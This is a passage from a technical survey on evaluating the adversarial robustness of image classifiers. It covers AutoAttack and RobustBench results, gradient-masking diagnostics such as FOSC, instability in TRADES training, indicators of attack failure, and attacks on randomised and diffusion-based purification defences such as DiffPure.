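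These counts are a fair measure of how unreliable published evaluations were, with some reservations. Some of the original figures came from a subset of the test images, which could account for a small difference but not one of 30 points. The sample also leaves out defences whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model.

No single attack would have been enough:

| Attack | Models with accuracy below the published figure | Largest gap to the best of the four |
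|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The last column gives the largest gap, on any one model, between the accuracy each attack left and the accuracy left by the strongest of the four. Square Attack lowered accuracy below the published figure on all nine MNIST models and was usually the strongest attack on them, although it looks weak in this table.

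The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. One model trained with bilateral adversarial training had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, about 20 points above the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. AutoAttack lowered it to 26.93%, about 17 points below Mądry's model.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves on models that designers submit, using fixed perturbation budgets. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Designers must share the trained model, though not necessarily with the public, and describe their method in a public paper.

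The leaderboard accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- **The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.** A model that rounds its inputs fails this condition. Testing it properly takes a method such as BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- **The same input always produces the same output.** Randomness adds noise to the gradients, and it also means that robust accuracy needs a different definition.
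- **The model does not run an optimisation loop to classify an image.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They put reliable evaluation ahead of accepting every kind of defence, and acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. Its best entries have mostly been variants of adversarial training, so AutoAttack's record there is weak evidence of how it would do on other kinds of defence.

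AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some models that meet all three conditions. One was another k-Winners-Take-All model, whose designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved. This automates one of the five warning signs of gradient masking from 2018. The flag can catch only masking that Square Attack gets around, so a model that withstands all four attacks will not trigger it.

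The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks. It has separate columns for the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure, which is the lowest accuracy from any valid evaluation. The two are identical for most entries. This may be because other attacks failed to lower the accuracy, or because nobody has tried or submitted one.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for ℓ∞ changes was a model that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They studied how robustness grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best model was trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's model under the same test. The top CIFAR-100 entry reached 42.66%.

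On both lists, the second-place model would have ranked first on its AutoAttack score alone, but an adaptive test with BPDA lowered its accuracy. Both models use MeanSparse, a component that designers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. RobustBench also lists the original models without MeanSparse, so readers can check whether it helped. They can make the same comparison for Stable Neural ODE, a defence that adds a block based on differential equations to an existing model.

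| Added component | Original model, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE on a CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

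Under AutoAttack, each component appeared to improve the original model by 1 to 5 points. After the additional tests, every modified model scored lower than the original. For Stable Neural ODE, evaluators generated adversarial examples on the original model and used them against the modified one. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the components made the models less robust, but they do remove the evidence that the components helped.

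### Building an ensemble automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with a method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, each with eight possible iteration counts. At each stage, it adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per iteration. It stops when no candidate breaks any additional images or when the next addition would take the ensemble's total above 1,000 iterations.

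Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 iterations, B breaks 50 in 100 iterations, and C breaks 30 in 50 iterations. A goes first because it breaks the most images per iteration, 0.8. Suppose also that B breaks 15 of the images A missed and C breaks 10 of them. B would then add 0.15 images per iteration and C would add 0.2, so C goes next even though B breaks more images by itself.

This greedy method guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of iterations. The guarantee holds because each image can be broken only once and the gain from adding any attack shrinks as the ensemble grows. This is a loose bound, because if the best ensemble could break half of the images, AutoAE is certain to break only about 32%. It also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble, and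 it doesn't cover attacks outside the pool.

Liu and colleagues used AutoAE to build one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using two older adversarially trained models, and then ran both unchanged on 45 other leading defences from RobustBench. On 29 of these, AutoAE found a lower accuracy than the lowest known in early 2022. For 22 of the 29, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The largest difference was 3.28 points, and those for the five ImageNet models ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points. The results showed that a program could match an ensemble chosen by experts, but they also suggested that, on most of these models, similar attacks could lower accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack had.

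Liu and colleagues report a much larger effect from building an ensemble for one specific defence, the CIFAR-10 model then in first place. Their ensemble lowered the model's accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. This result needs independent confirmation because the ensemble consisted of four standard attacks, and the model's designers had already used close variants of most of them to get 66.56%. RobustBench still listed 66.56% in April 2026. That isn't decisive, since it did not list AutoAE's 66.53% either, but a real drop of 20 points on a leading model would have been a major finding.

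### Where a fixed ensemble fails

RobustBench excludes two of the known problem cases, randomised defences and defences with an optimisation loop. Randomised defences need tests with repeated runs and averaged gradients. Defences with an optimisation loop are a problem mainly because attacking them takes so much computation. Defense-GAN, for example, classifies an image by first searching for the most similar image that a generative network can produce. If that search takes 200 steps, an attacker has to compute gradients through all 200 for each iteration of the attack. AutoAttack's 1,900 iterations would then require 380,000 search steps per image. An evaluator who skips the loop to save time is attacking a different model. Croce and colleagues say that such defences usually need adaptive attacks with hand-designed losses, but they do not measure how far off AutoAttack would be.

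Masking can also defeat several of the attacks at once. Three of the four use gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless leaves the evaluator with one run of Square Attack. This is roughly what happened with the k-Winners-Take-All model. FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its original 79.28%, the two versions of APGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a more extreme case, in which adaptive attacks left accuracy about 50 points lower than AutoAttack did.

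A fixed test also gives designers a known target, which can distort the results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a designer tries 20 variants of a defence that all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overstates each variant's accuracy by a random amount between 0 and 2 points. The average variant will score 51%, but the best of the 20 will score about 51.9% on average, and the designer will publish that one. The more variants people try against the same test, the more its errors influence which ones succeed.

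The four added components in the table above are consistent with this, since each raised the score under AutoAttack and lowered it under a different attack. These results don't show that anyone deliberately tuned a defence to the test, because a component can mask gradients by accident, and designers have good reason to publish the version that scores best on the standard benchmark.

RobustBench's main protection against defences tuned too closely to AutoAttack is its column for the best known accuracy. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks for this purpose and treats them as complementary to AutoAttack. This works when someone takes the time to attack an entry, which is more likely for a model near the top of the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues have also said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard ensemble consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. A new ensemble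 would remove the advantage of defences tuned to the old one, although designers could start tuning to the new one as soon as it was public.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum that any new defence should have to pass, not as a final test, which answers most of the objections to it. It takes little enough compute that designers have little excuse for not running it first. A defence that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

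The reply is less convincing when people use AutoAttack scores to rank defences. Running the same attacks on every model removes differences in the evaluators' skill, but the attacks can still overstate some models' robustness more than others'. AutoAttack overstated the robust accuracy of the top MeanSparse model by at least 2.18 percentage points, which was enough to rank that model above the one it was built from.

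## Checking whether an attack has converged

When PGD or AutoAttack fails to change a model's prediction on an image, the failure is weak evidence of robustness unless the search was thorough. The attack result records only whether the label changed. A convergence diagnostic measures whether further search is likely to make progress, for example by estimating how much further the loss could rise. A good diagnostic reading is a reason to trust a failed attack, but it doesn't measure robustness, because an attack can converge whether or not the model is robust.

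### The first-order stationary condition

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a diagnostic called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Suppose an attack that began at the image x has reached the point xᵏ after k steps, and let g be the gradient of the loss there. If the loss were linear around xᵏ, moving to another point z would raise it by ⟨z − xᵏ, g⟩, which is each pixel's move times its gradient, summed over all pixels. FOSC is the largest such rise still available within the budget:

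FOSC(xᵏ) = max ⟨z − xᵏ, g⟩, over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

For an ℓ∞ budget, this maximum has an exact formula. Write z − xᵏ as (z − x) − (xᵏ − x). Only z − x depends on the choice of z, and it can be at most ε for each pixel. The best choice moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which contributes ε|gᵢ| per pixel and ε‖g‖₁ in total. So

FOSC(xᵏ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x, g⟩.

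For a two-pixel image with g = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the attack has changed the image by (0.1, −0.1), the second term is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and FOSC is 0, because neither pixel can move further in the direction that raises the loss. If the change is (0.1, 0.1), the second term is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and FOSC is 0.2. Moving the second pixel by 0.2, to the other end of its range, would raise the loss by about 0.2.

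The FOSC formula ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel can't get any darker, but FOSC still counts the increase in loss from darkening it. On images with large black areas, FOSC can therefore stay above zero even after the attack has converged.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a small CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained. They attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy was lower in the groups with lower FOSC, and the relationship was roughly linear. They also tracked 20 individual images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. The main advantage of FOSC over the loss is that an evaluator knows in advance what value a finished search should reach. However, the test compared images on one model, so it doesn't show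 that a model with lower FOSC is less robust than another.

### Gradient cosine similarity

Another diagnostic looks at the path the attack took. Step-wise gradient cosine similarity compares the direction of the gradient at every pair of steps and averages the results:

SGCS = average of cos(sign(gᵢ), sign(gⱼ)) over all pairs of different steps i and j.

The cosine of two sign vectors is the share of pixels on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the signs at three steps on a two-pixel image are (+, −), (+, −) and (+, +), the first two steps have a cosine of 1 and the other two pairs have a cosine of 0, so the average is 1/3. An average near 1 means the attack kept moving in the same direction, while an average near 0 means each gradient poorly predicted the next, as happens on a rugged loss surface.

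### Unstable training runs in TRADES

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used both diagnostics on a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)), over all allowed δ.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term penalises the model if an allowed change to the image can shift its output, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the altered image with the correct label, while TRADES compares it with the model's own output on the unaltered image.

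Li and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random seeds, at a budget of 8/255. Some runs came out very differently from others:

| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

A researcher who chose between these models by their accuracy under PGD, or on unaltered images, would pick the unstable one, which has about half the robust accuracy of the other under AutoAttack. Most of the unstable model's further drop in accuracy under AutoAttack came from Square Attack, the black-box attack in the set. The three gradient-based attacks each left the model with about 19% accuracy, so its gradients were masked.

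To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten models at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The gap was about 0.2 points for the regular run above and 16.6 for the unstable one. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten. Batch size is the number of images per training update, and the learning rate (LR) sets the size of each update.

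| β | Batch 512, LR 0.1 | Batch 256, LR 0.1 | Batch 128, LR 0.1 | Batch 128, LR 0.05 | Batch 128, LR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A low β, small batches and a high learning rate all made instability more likely. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. Lowering the learning rate during training, as is common, did not remove the problem. With that change, all three runs at β = 1 were unstable. They averaged 28.8% under PGD, close to the 29.4% average at β = 6, but only 4.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.4% at β = 6.

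These counts include only large failures, because a run with a 7-point gap is still classed as regular. They are also not a reason to reject TRADES as a whole, since at β = 6 only 2 of the 50 CIFAR-100 runs in the table were unstable. The practical risk is at lower values of β, which someone might choose to keep more accuracy on unaltered images.

The diagnostics revealed the failure during training, but accuracy under PGD did not. In the run that Li and colleagues studied most closely, FOSC rose sharply and gradient cosine similarity fell around epoch 102 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. In some epochs, the model even classified the attacked training images better than the unaltered ones, which suggests that it had learned to counter the particular attack used in training. The best evidence for this explanation is that the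 gap between PGD and AutoAttack returned to its normal size of about 4 points when Li and colleagues replaced the attack inside TRADES with ordinary PGD, which pushes the output away from the correct label. With this change, accuracy on unaltered images was about 3 points lower than in regular runs.

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call "self-healing". In one of them, accuracy on the unaltered training images dipped at epoch 142 and FOSC dropped almost to zero. They attribute this to a difficult batch that caused a large update, which moved the model out of the rugged region. As a remedy, they try to provoke a similar update whenever FOSC for an epoch exceeds a threshold, by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also don't save any model whose FOSC is above the threshold.

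With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is close to the average for regular runs. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of not saving models with high FOSC. Not saving those models might account for much of the improvement by itself, because a run that is normal until epoch 102 already has good earlier versions to choose from.

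### When the diagnostics mislead

Masking made FOSC rise in the TRADES runs, but other kinds of masking can leave it at zero. If the gradient vanishes, both terms in the formula vanish too, and FOSC is zero before the attack has taken a step. Wang and colleagues count a zero gradient as convergence because the gradient is also zero at a true peak of the loss. FOSC alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack reached a peak or started in a flat region and never moved.

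An attack on a defensively distilled model can fail and still look converged, because the model's logits are so far apart that its gradients vanish. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports a robust accuracy of 95% for a distilled MNIST model attacked with 50 steps of PGD. The paper's convergence measure, which checks whether the loss is still improving near the end of the attack, gave 0, the best possible score. An attack that used the logits directly reduced accuracy to 1%.

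A tiny gradient can produce a good FOSC score by itself, which an evaluator can catch by also reporting the gradient's size. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ removes this effect. FOSC equals ε‖g‖₁ at the starting image, so the ratio starts at 1 and reaches 0 only if the pixels have moved to the correct ends of their ranges. In the two-pixel example, the change (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, which is a clear warning.

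The ratio doesn't help if the attack converges to the wrong local maximum. In the one-dimensional example from Ma and colleagues, the attack ends at +2 and misses the adversarial example at −2. FOSC is zero at +2 because the attack has gone as far as it can in the direction of the gradient, even though the gradient hasn't vanished. FOSC measures only whether the loss can rise from where the attack stopped, so a different starting point or loss might still lead to an adversarial example.

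Low gradient similarity is also ambiguous because it can occur when an attack succeeds, and it is a concern only if the attack fails. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) computed the similarity between the changes at consecutive PGD iterations on 25 CIFAR-10 models. Two published defences with signs of masking scored about 0.3, and the other nine scored between 0.53 and 0.67. But a network with no defence scored only 0.04, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gomes also found that scores depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs a trusted model with the same architecture for comparison.

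Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of an attack can reveal how robust a model is. The experiment used one small network design with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one model normally and two adversarially, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The normally trained model had a robust accuracy of 0%. The other two compared as follows:

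| Measurement | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |
| Gradient similarity at the first step | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Durgule concludes that the two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves and gradient alignment despite very different robustness, but differed clearly in the number of steps before the label changed. The measurements only partly support this. The loss curves were close, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but they came from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two models are almost equally robust. The 60-point difference in robustness appears only at a budget of 0.2. Gradient alignment was very different between the models at the first step.

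Steps to failure has a built-in advantage because it counts the images that survive the whole attack, and that count is close to robust accuracy. Even so, it can't have separated the two adversarially trained models by much at a budget of 0.1, because about 85% of correctly classified images survived on one model and 89% on the other (robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unaltered images). It clearly separated both from the normally trained model, which failed almost at once.

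The model with the lower gradient similarity was far more robust at a budget of 0.2. Either low similarity at the start is harmless here, or the model masks its gradients and PGD has overstated its robustness. A black-box attack could have helped decide between these explanations, but Durgule used only PGD. The study covers one small network and one dataset, so it justifies only caution about path-based diagnostics.

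### Six indicators of attack failure

No single measurement detects every way an attack can go wrong, and lists of symptoms have gaps too. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample to treating the five warning signs of masked gradients as a conclusive test. Pintor and colleagues listed what can fail at each stage of a gradient attack and paired each failure with an automatic check and a fix.

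| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many samples |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not one | Return the best point found |
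| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, an ordinary programming error, in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. On a k-Winners-Take-All model, the error hid successful attacks on 23% of the images. The last two fixes in the table still require someone who understands the defence.

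The researchers tested the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 images for each. The original attacks had left robust accuracies between 32% and 95%, and each attack triggered at least one indicator. Fixing the attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Several of the researchers had helped develop one of the seven defences, a detector called Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had broken before. Its robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. Two sound evaluations, of an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators.

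This is good evidence that the indicators detect known mistakes, because Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences for having flawed evaluations. It is weaker evidence about false alarms. For instance, the incomplete-optimisation check will flag any ten-step attack that makes progress, because all of its improvement falls within the last ten steps. The check was right to flag the ensemble diversity defence, whose original test used ten steps, but it would also have flagged a ten-step attack that had converged after five.

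False alarms are a larger concern for unconstrained attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six further models, most of them from RobustBench. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images, even with no limit on the size of the change, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes ran unlimited PGD on three of the same models and reduced accuracy to 0% on each. For the adversarial interpolation model, Ma and colleagues reported none of the five warning signs, while Gomes's unlimited attack left it with 4% accuracy, which is one of the signs. The outcome of this check therefore depends on how the evaluator runs the attack. A failed unlimited attack shows that a particular search got stuck, but it doesn't establish that the same attack missed any adversarial examples within a budget of 8/255.

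Pintor and colleagues accept that a model isn't proven robust just because an attack triggers none of the six indicators. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs without showing that none remain.

### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators look for symptoms while an attack runs. A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed such a test, which Zhang and colleagues later used on "Ensemble everything everywhere". For each test image, it works like this:

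1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all of them through the defended model, keeping every layer except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model and record whether it finds a point in the other class.

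Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random guessing with about as many queries as the attack uses, because passing a test that guessing can pass is not evidence that the attack is strong.

They applied this test to thirteen published defences with weak evaluations, and eleven of the original attacks failed it. Nobody had previously broken two of the defences those attacks had evaluated. The original attack on one of them found the planted examples only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector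 to reject suspicious images, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% on the test and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack might pass by luck if the detector rarely rejects the planted examples. In this inverted version, the planted examples are points the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one version or the other.

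Two flawed evaluations passed the test, for different reasons. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified model makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

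The most serious objection to the method is that the evaluator controls the test's difficulty. More inner points make the planted examples harder to find, and more edge points make them easier to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse. This avoids failing a good attack on an unreasonably hard problem, but it also leaves some room for a designer to adjust the test in order to pass. On one defence, increasing the difficulty did rank the attacks correctly. As the test got harder, PGD and APGD began to fail while FAB kept succeeding. FAB was also the strongest attack on the real defence, reducing accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for APGD and 32.3% for PGD.

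The test can also miss gradient masking in a defence's last layer, because it replaces that layer. Zimmermann and colleagues scale the new layer's outputs to the range of the old ones, which preserves problems caused by widely separated logits. But a two-class layer can't reproduce problems that come from interactions among ten classes. Defences that don't end in a simple linear layer need their own version of the test, which may be impossible to build for some designs.

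A failed test doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks that broke the thirteen defences scored below 95% on the test, but the adversarial examples they found are still real. The low score means only that a better attack might find more. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had failed the test, and Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss along two directions from an image to see what was blocking the search. The loss surface was full of spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices removed most of them but left a large dip that could still trap an attack. Averaging over many random choices revealed a steadier overall slope.

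## Testing defences that use randomness

A randomised defence can give different answers to the same image. This randomness made it harder to search for adversarial examples against the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere". It also makes failure harder to define, because an altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. For the well-known defence DiffPure, published figures for robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget range from about 10% to more than 80%. Better attacks explain part of that range, and different ways of counting failures explain much of the rest.

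### Four ways to count failures

A draw is one run of the model with fresh random numbers. Evaluators have used four measures of robust accuracy:

- One draw: the evaluator runs the model once on each altered image and counts the correct answers.
- Average over draws: the evaluator runs it several times per image and averages the share of correct answers. This estimates the same quantity as one draw, with less noise.
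- Worst of N draws: an image counts as robust only if all N answers are correct.
- Majority of N draws: an image counts as robust if the most common of the N answers is correct.

Suppose an altered image fools the model with probability 0.1 in each draw, independently of the others. A single draw is then right 90% of the time, but all ten draws are right only 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the time. The majority of ten is almost always right. The measures move even further apart when errors are more common:

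| Chance of error per draw | One draw | All of ten draws | Majority of ten | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 34.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.6% | 83% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.01% | 37% | 1% |

A tie counts as correct in the majority-vote figures, on the assumption that an attacker must win more than half of the draws. If ties counted as errors, the 83% would be 63%. Voting makes the more likely answer more certain, so it helps the defender when the chance of error on each draw is below one half and the attacker when it is above.

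An average over a test set doesn't determine the other measures. Suppose two defences both average 90% on 100 images. The first always fails on the same ten images, so its worst-of-ten and majority figures are also 90%. The second fails on each image in a random 10% of draws, so its worst-of-ten figure is about 35% and its majority figure is almost 100%. Readers can work out all of these figures if the evaluator publishes the failure rate for each image.

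The right measure depends on how people use the system. One-draw accuracy fits a system that processes each input once and gives an attacker one attempt. The worst of N fits an attacker who can submit the same input N times and needs only one success, as with a login system that locks after ten attempts. A spam filter usually has no such limit, so a patient attacker can succeed if the chance of error is above zero. The majority of N fits a system that runs the model N times before each answer. An attacker can resubmit to that system too. If each draw has a 0.4 probability of error, a majority of ten answers ten submissions in a row correctly only 16% of the time, while a majority of 128 does so 92% of the time.

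Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, called the advantage an attacker gains from repeated submission the "nag factor". They proposed removing it by fixing the random seed, so that the same image always gets the same answer. They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. A fixed seed stops only exact resubmissions, since an attacker can still make a tiny change to the image and try again. But it also gives the evaluator a deterministic model, which is much easier to test.

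### Averaging gradients over the randomness

The standard way to average an attack's gradients over a defence's randomness is expectation over transformation, or EOT. At each step of the attack, the attacker runs the defended model N times on the current image and averages the gradients:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(Tᵢ(x)), y), summed over i = 1, …, N.

Here Tᵢ is the random processing in draw i, f is the classifier and L is the loss. The average approximates the gradient of the expected loss, so an attack that uses it tends to find changes that work in many draws rather than just one.

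With few samples, this average is noisy, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of N. Suppose the true average gradient at some pixel is 1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the estimated gradient, which would be right 58% of the time with one sample, 74% with ten, and 99% with 128. An attack with ten samples would move about a quarter of such pixels the wrong way at every step. More steps can partly make up for this, but an evaluator who stops early will overstate the model's robustness.

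In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured this noise on a CIFAR-10 image that DiffPure had processed. They estimated the gradient 20 times at each sample size. The estimates got closer together until about 64 samples, whereas earlier evaluations had typically used 10 to 20.

### How diffusion-based purification works

Most of the recent argument about randomised defences concerns diffusion-based purification, which adds random noise to an input and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images, and people mostly use such models to generate pictures. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

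1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is random noise and α is about 0.9.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise in the image, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
3. Repeat step 2 about 100 times, until the noise level reaches zero.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The noise in step 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, which is about five times the largest change an attacker can make at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The designers expected the noise to mask the attacker's change and the denoising steps to restore a natural image of the same object. More noise masks the change better but also destroys details that the classifier needs.

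A white-box attacker has to compute gradients through about 100 successive runs of a large network. The usual software stores every intermediate value to do this, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Evaluators therefore used shortcuts, and many early robustness figures were high because those shortcuts weakened the attacks.

One shortcut is BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works on blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change a clean image, but not on diffusion models, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10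 images and measured one-draw accuracy of 80.4% with BPDA and 43.5% with exact gradients.

### From the adjoint method to DiffHammer

The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards through the denoising process. This method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

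Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process" that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Ordinary software can compute exact gradients through this shorter process. The attacker uses it to find a change to the input, then tests that change on the full defence. With PGD and 20 EOT samples, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%, while AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, left it at 63.6%. Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT for these defences, using gradients through the whole process if memory allows and through the surrogate otherwise.

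Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with its random noise held constant. Under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, the random version kept 88% accuracy and the fixed version 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and alternating among three matched full randomness. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But later attacks left the random version with less than 50% accuracy, so the 88% is mainly due to a weak attack. The experiment is better evidence that very little randomness is enough to disrupt such an attack.

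*DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness. Its attack saves memory by recomputing the denoising process in segments. It also adds a loss at intermediate steps to push the partly denoised image away from its normal path. DiffPure's reported accuracy under this attack was 46.9%, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure.

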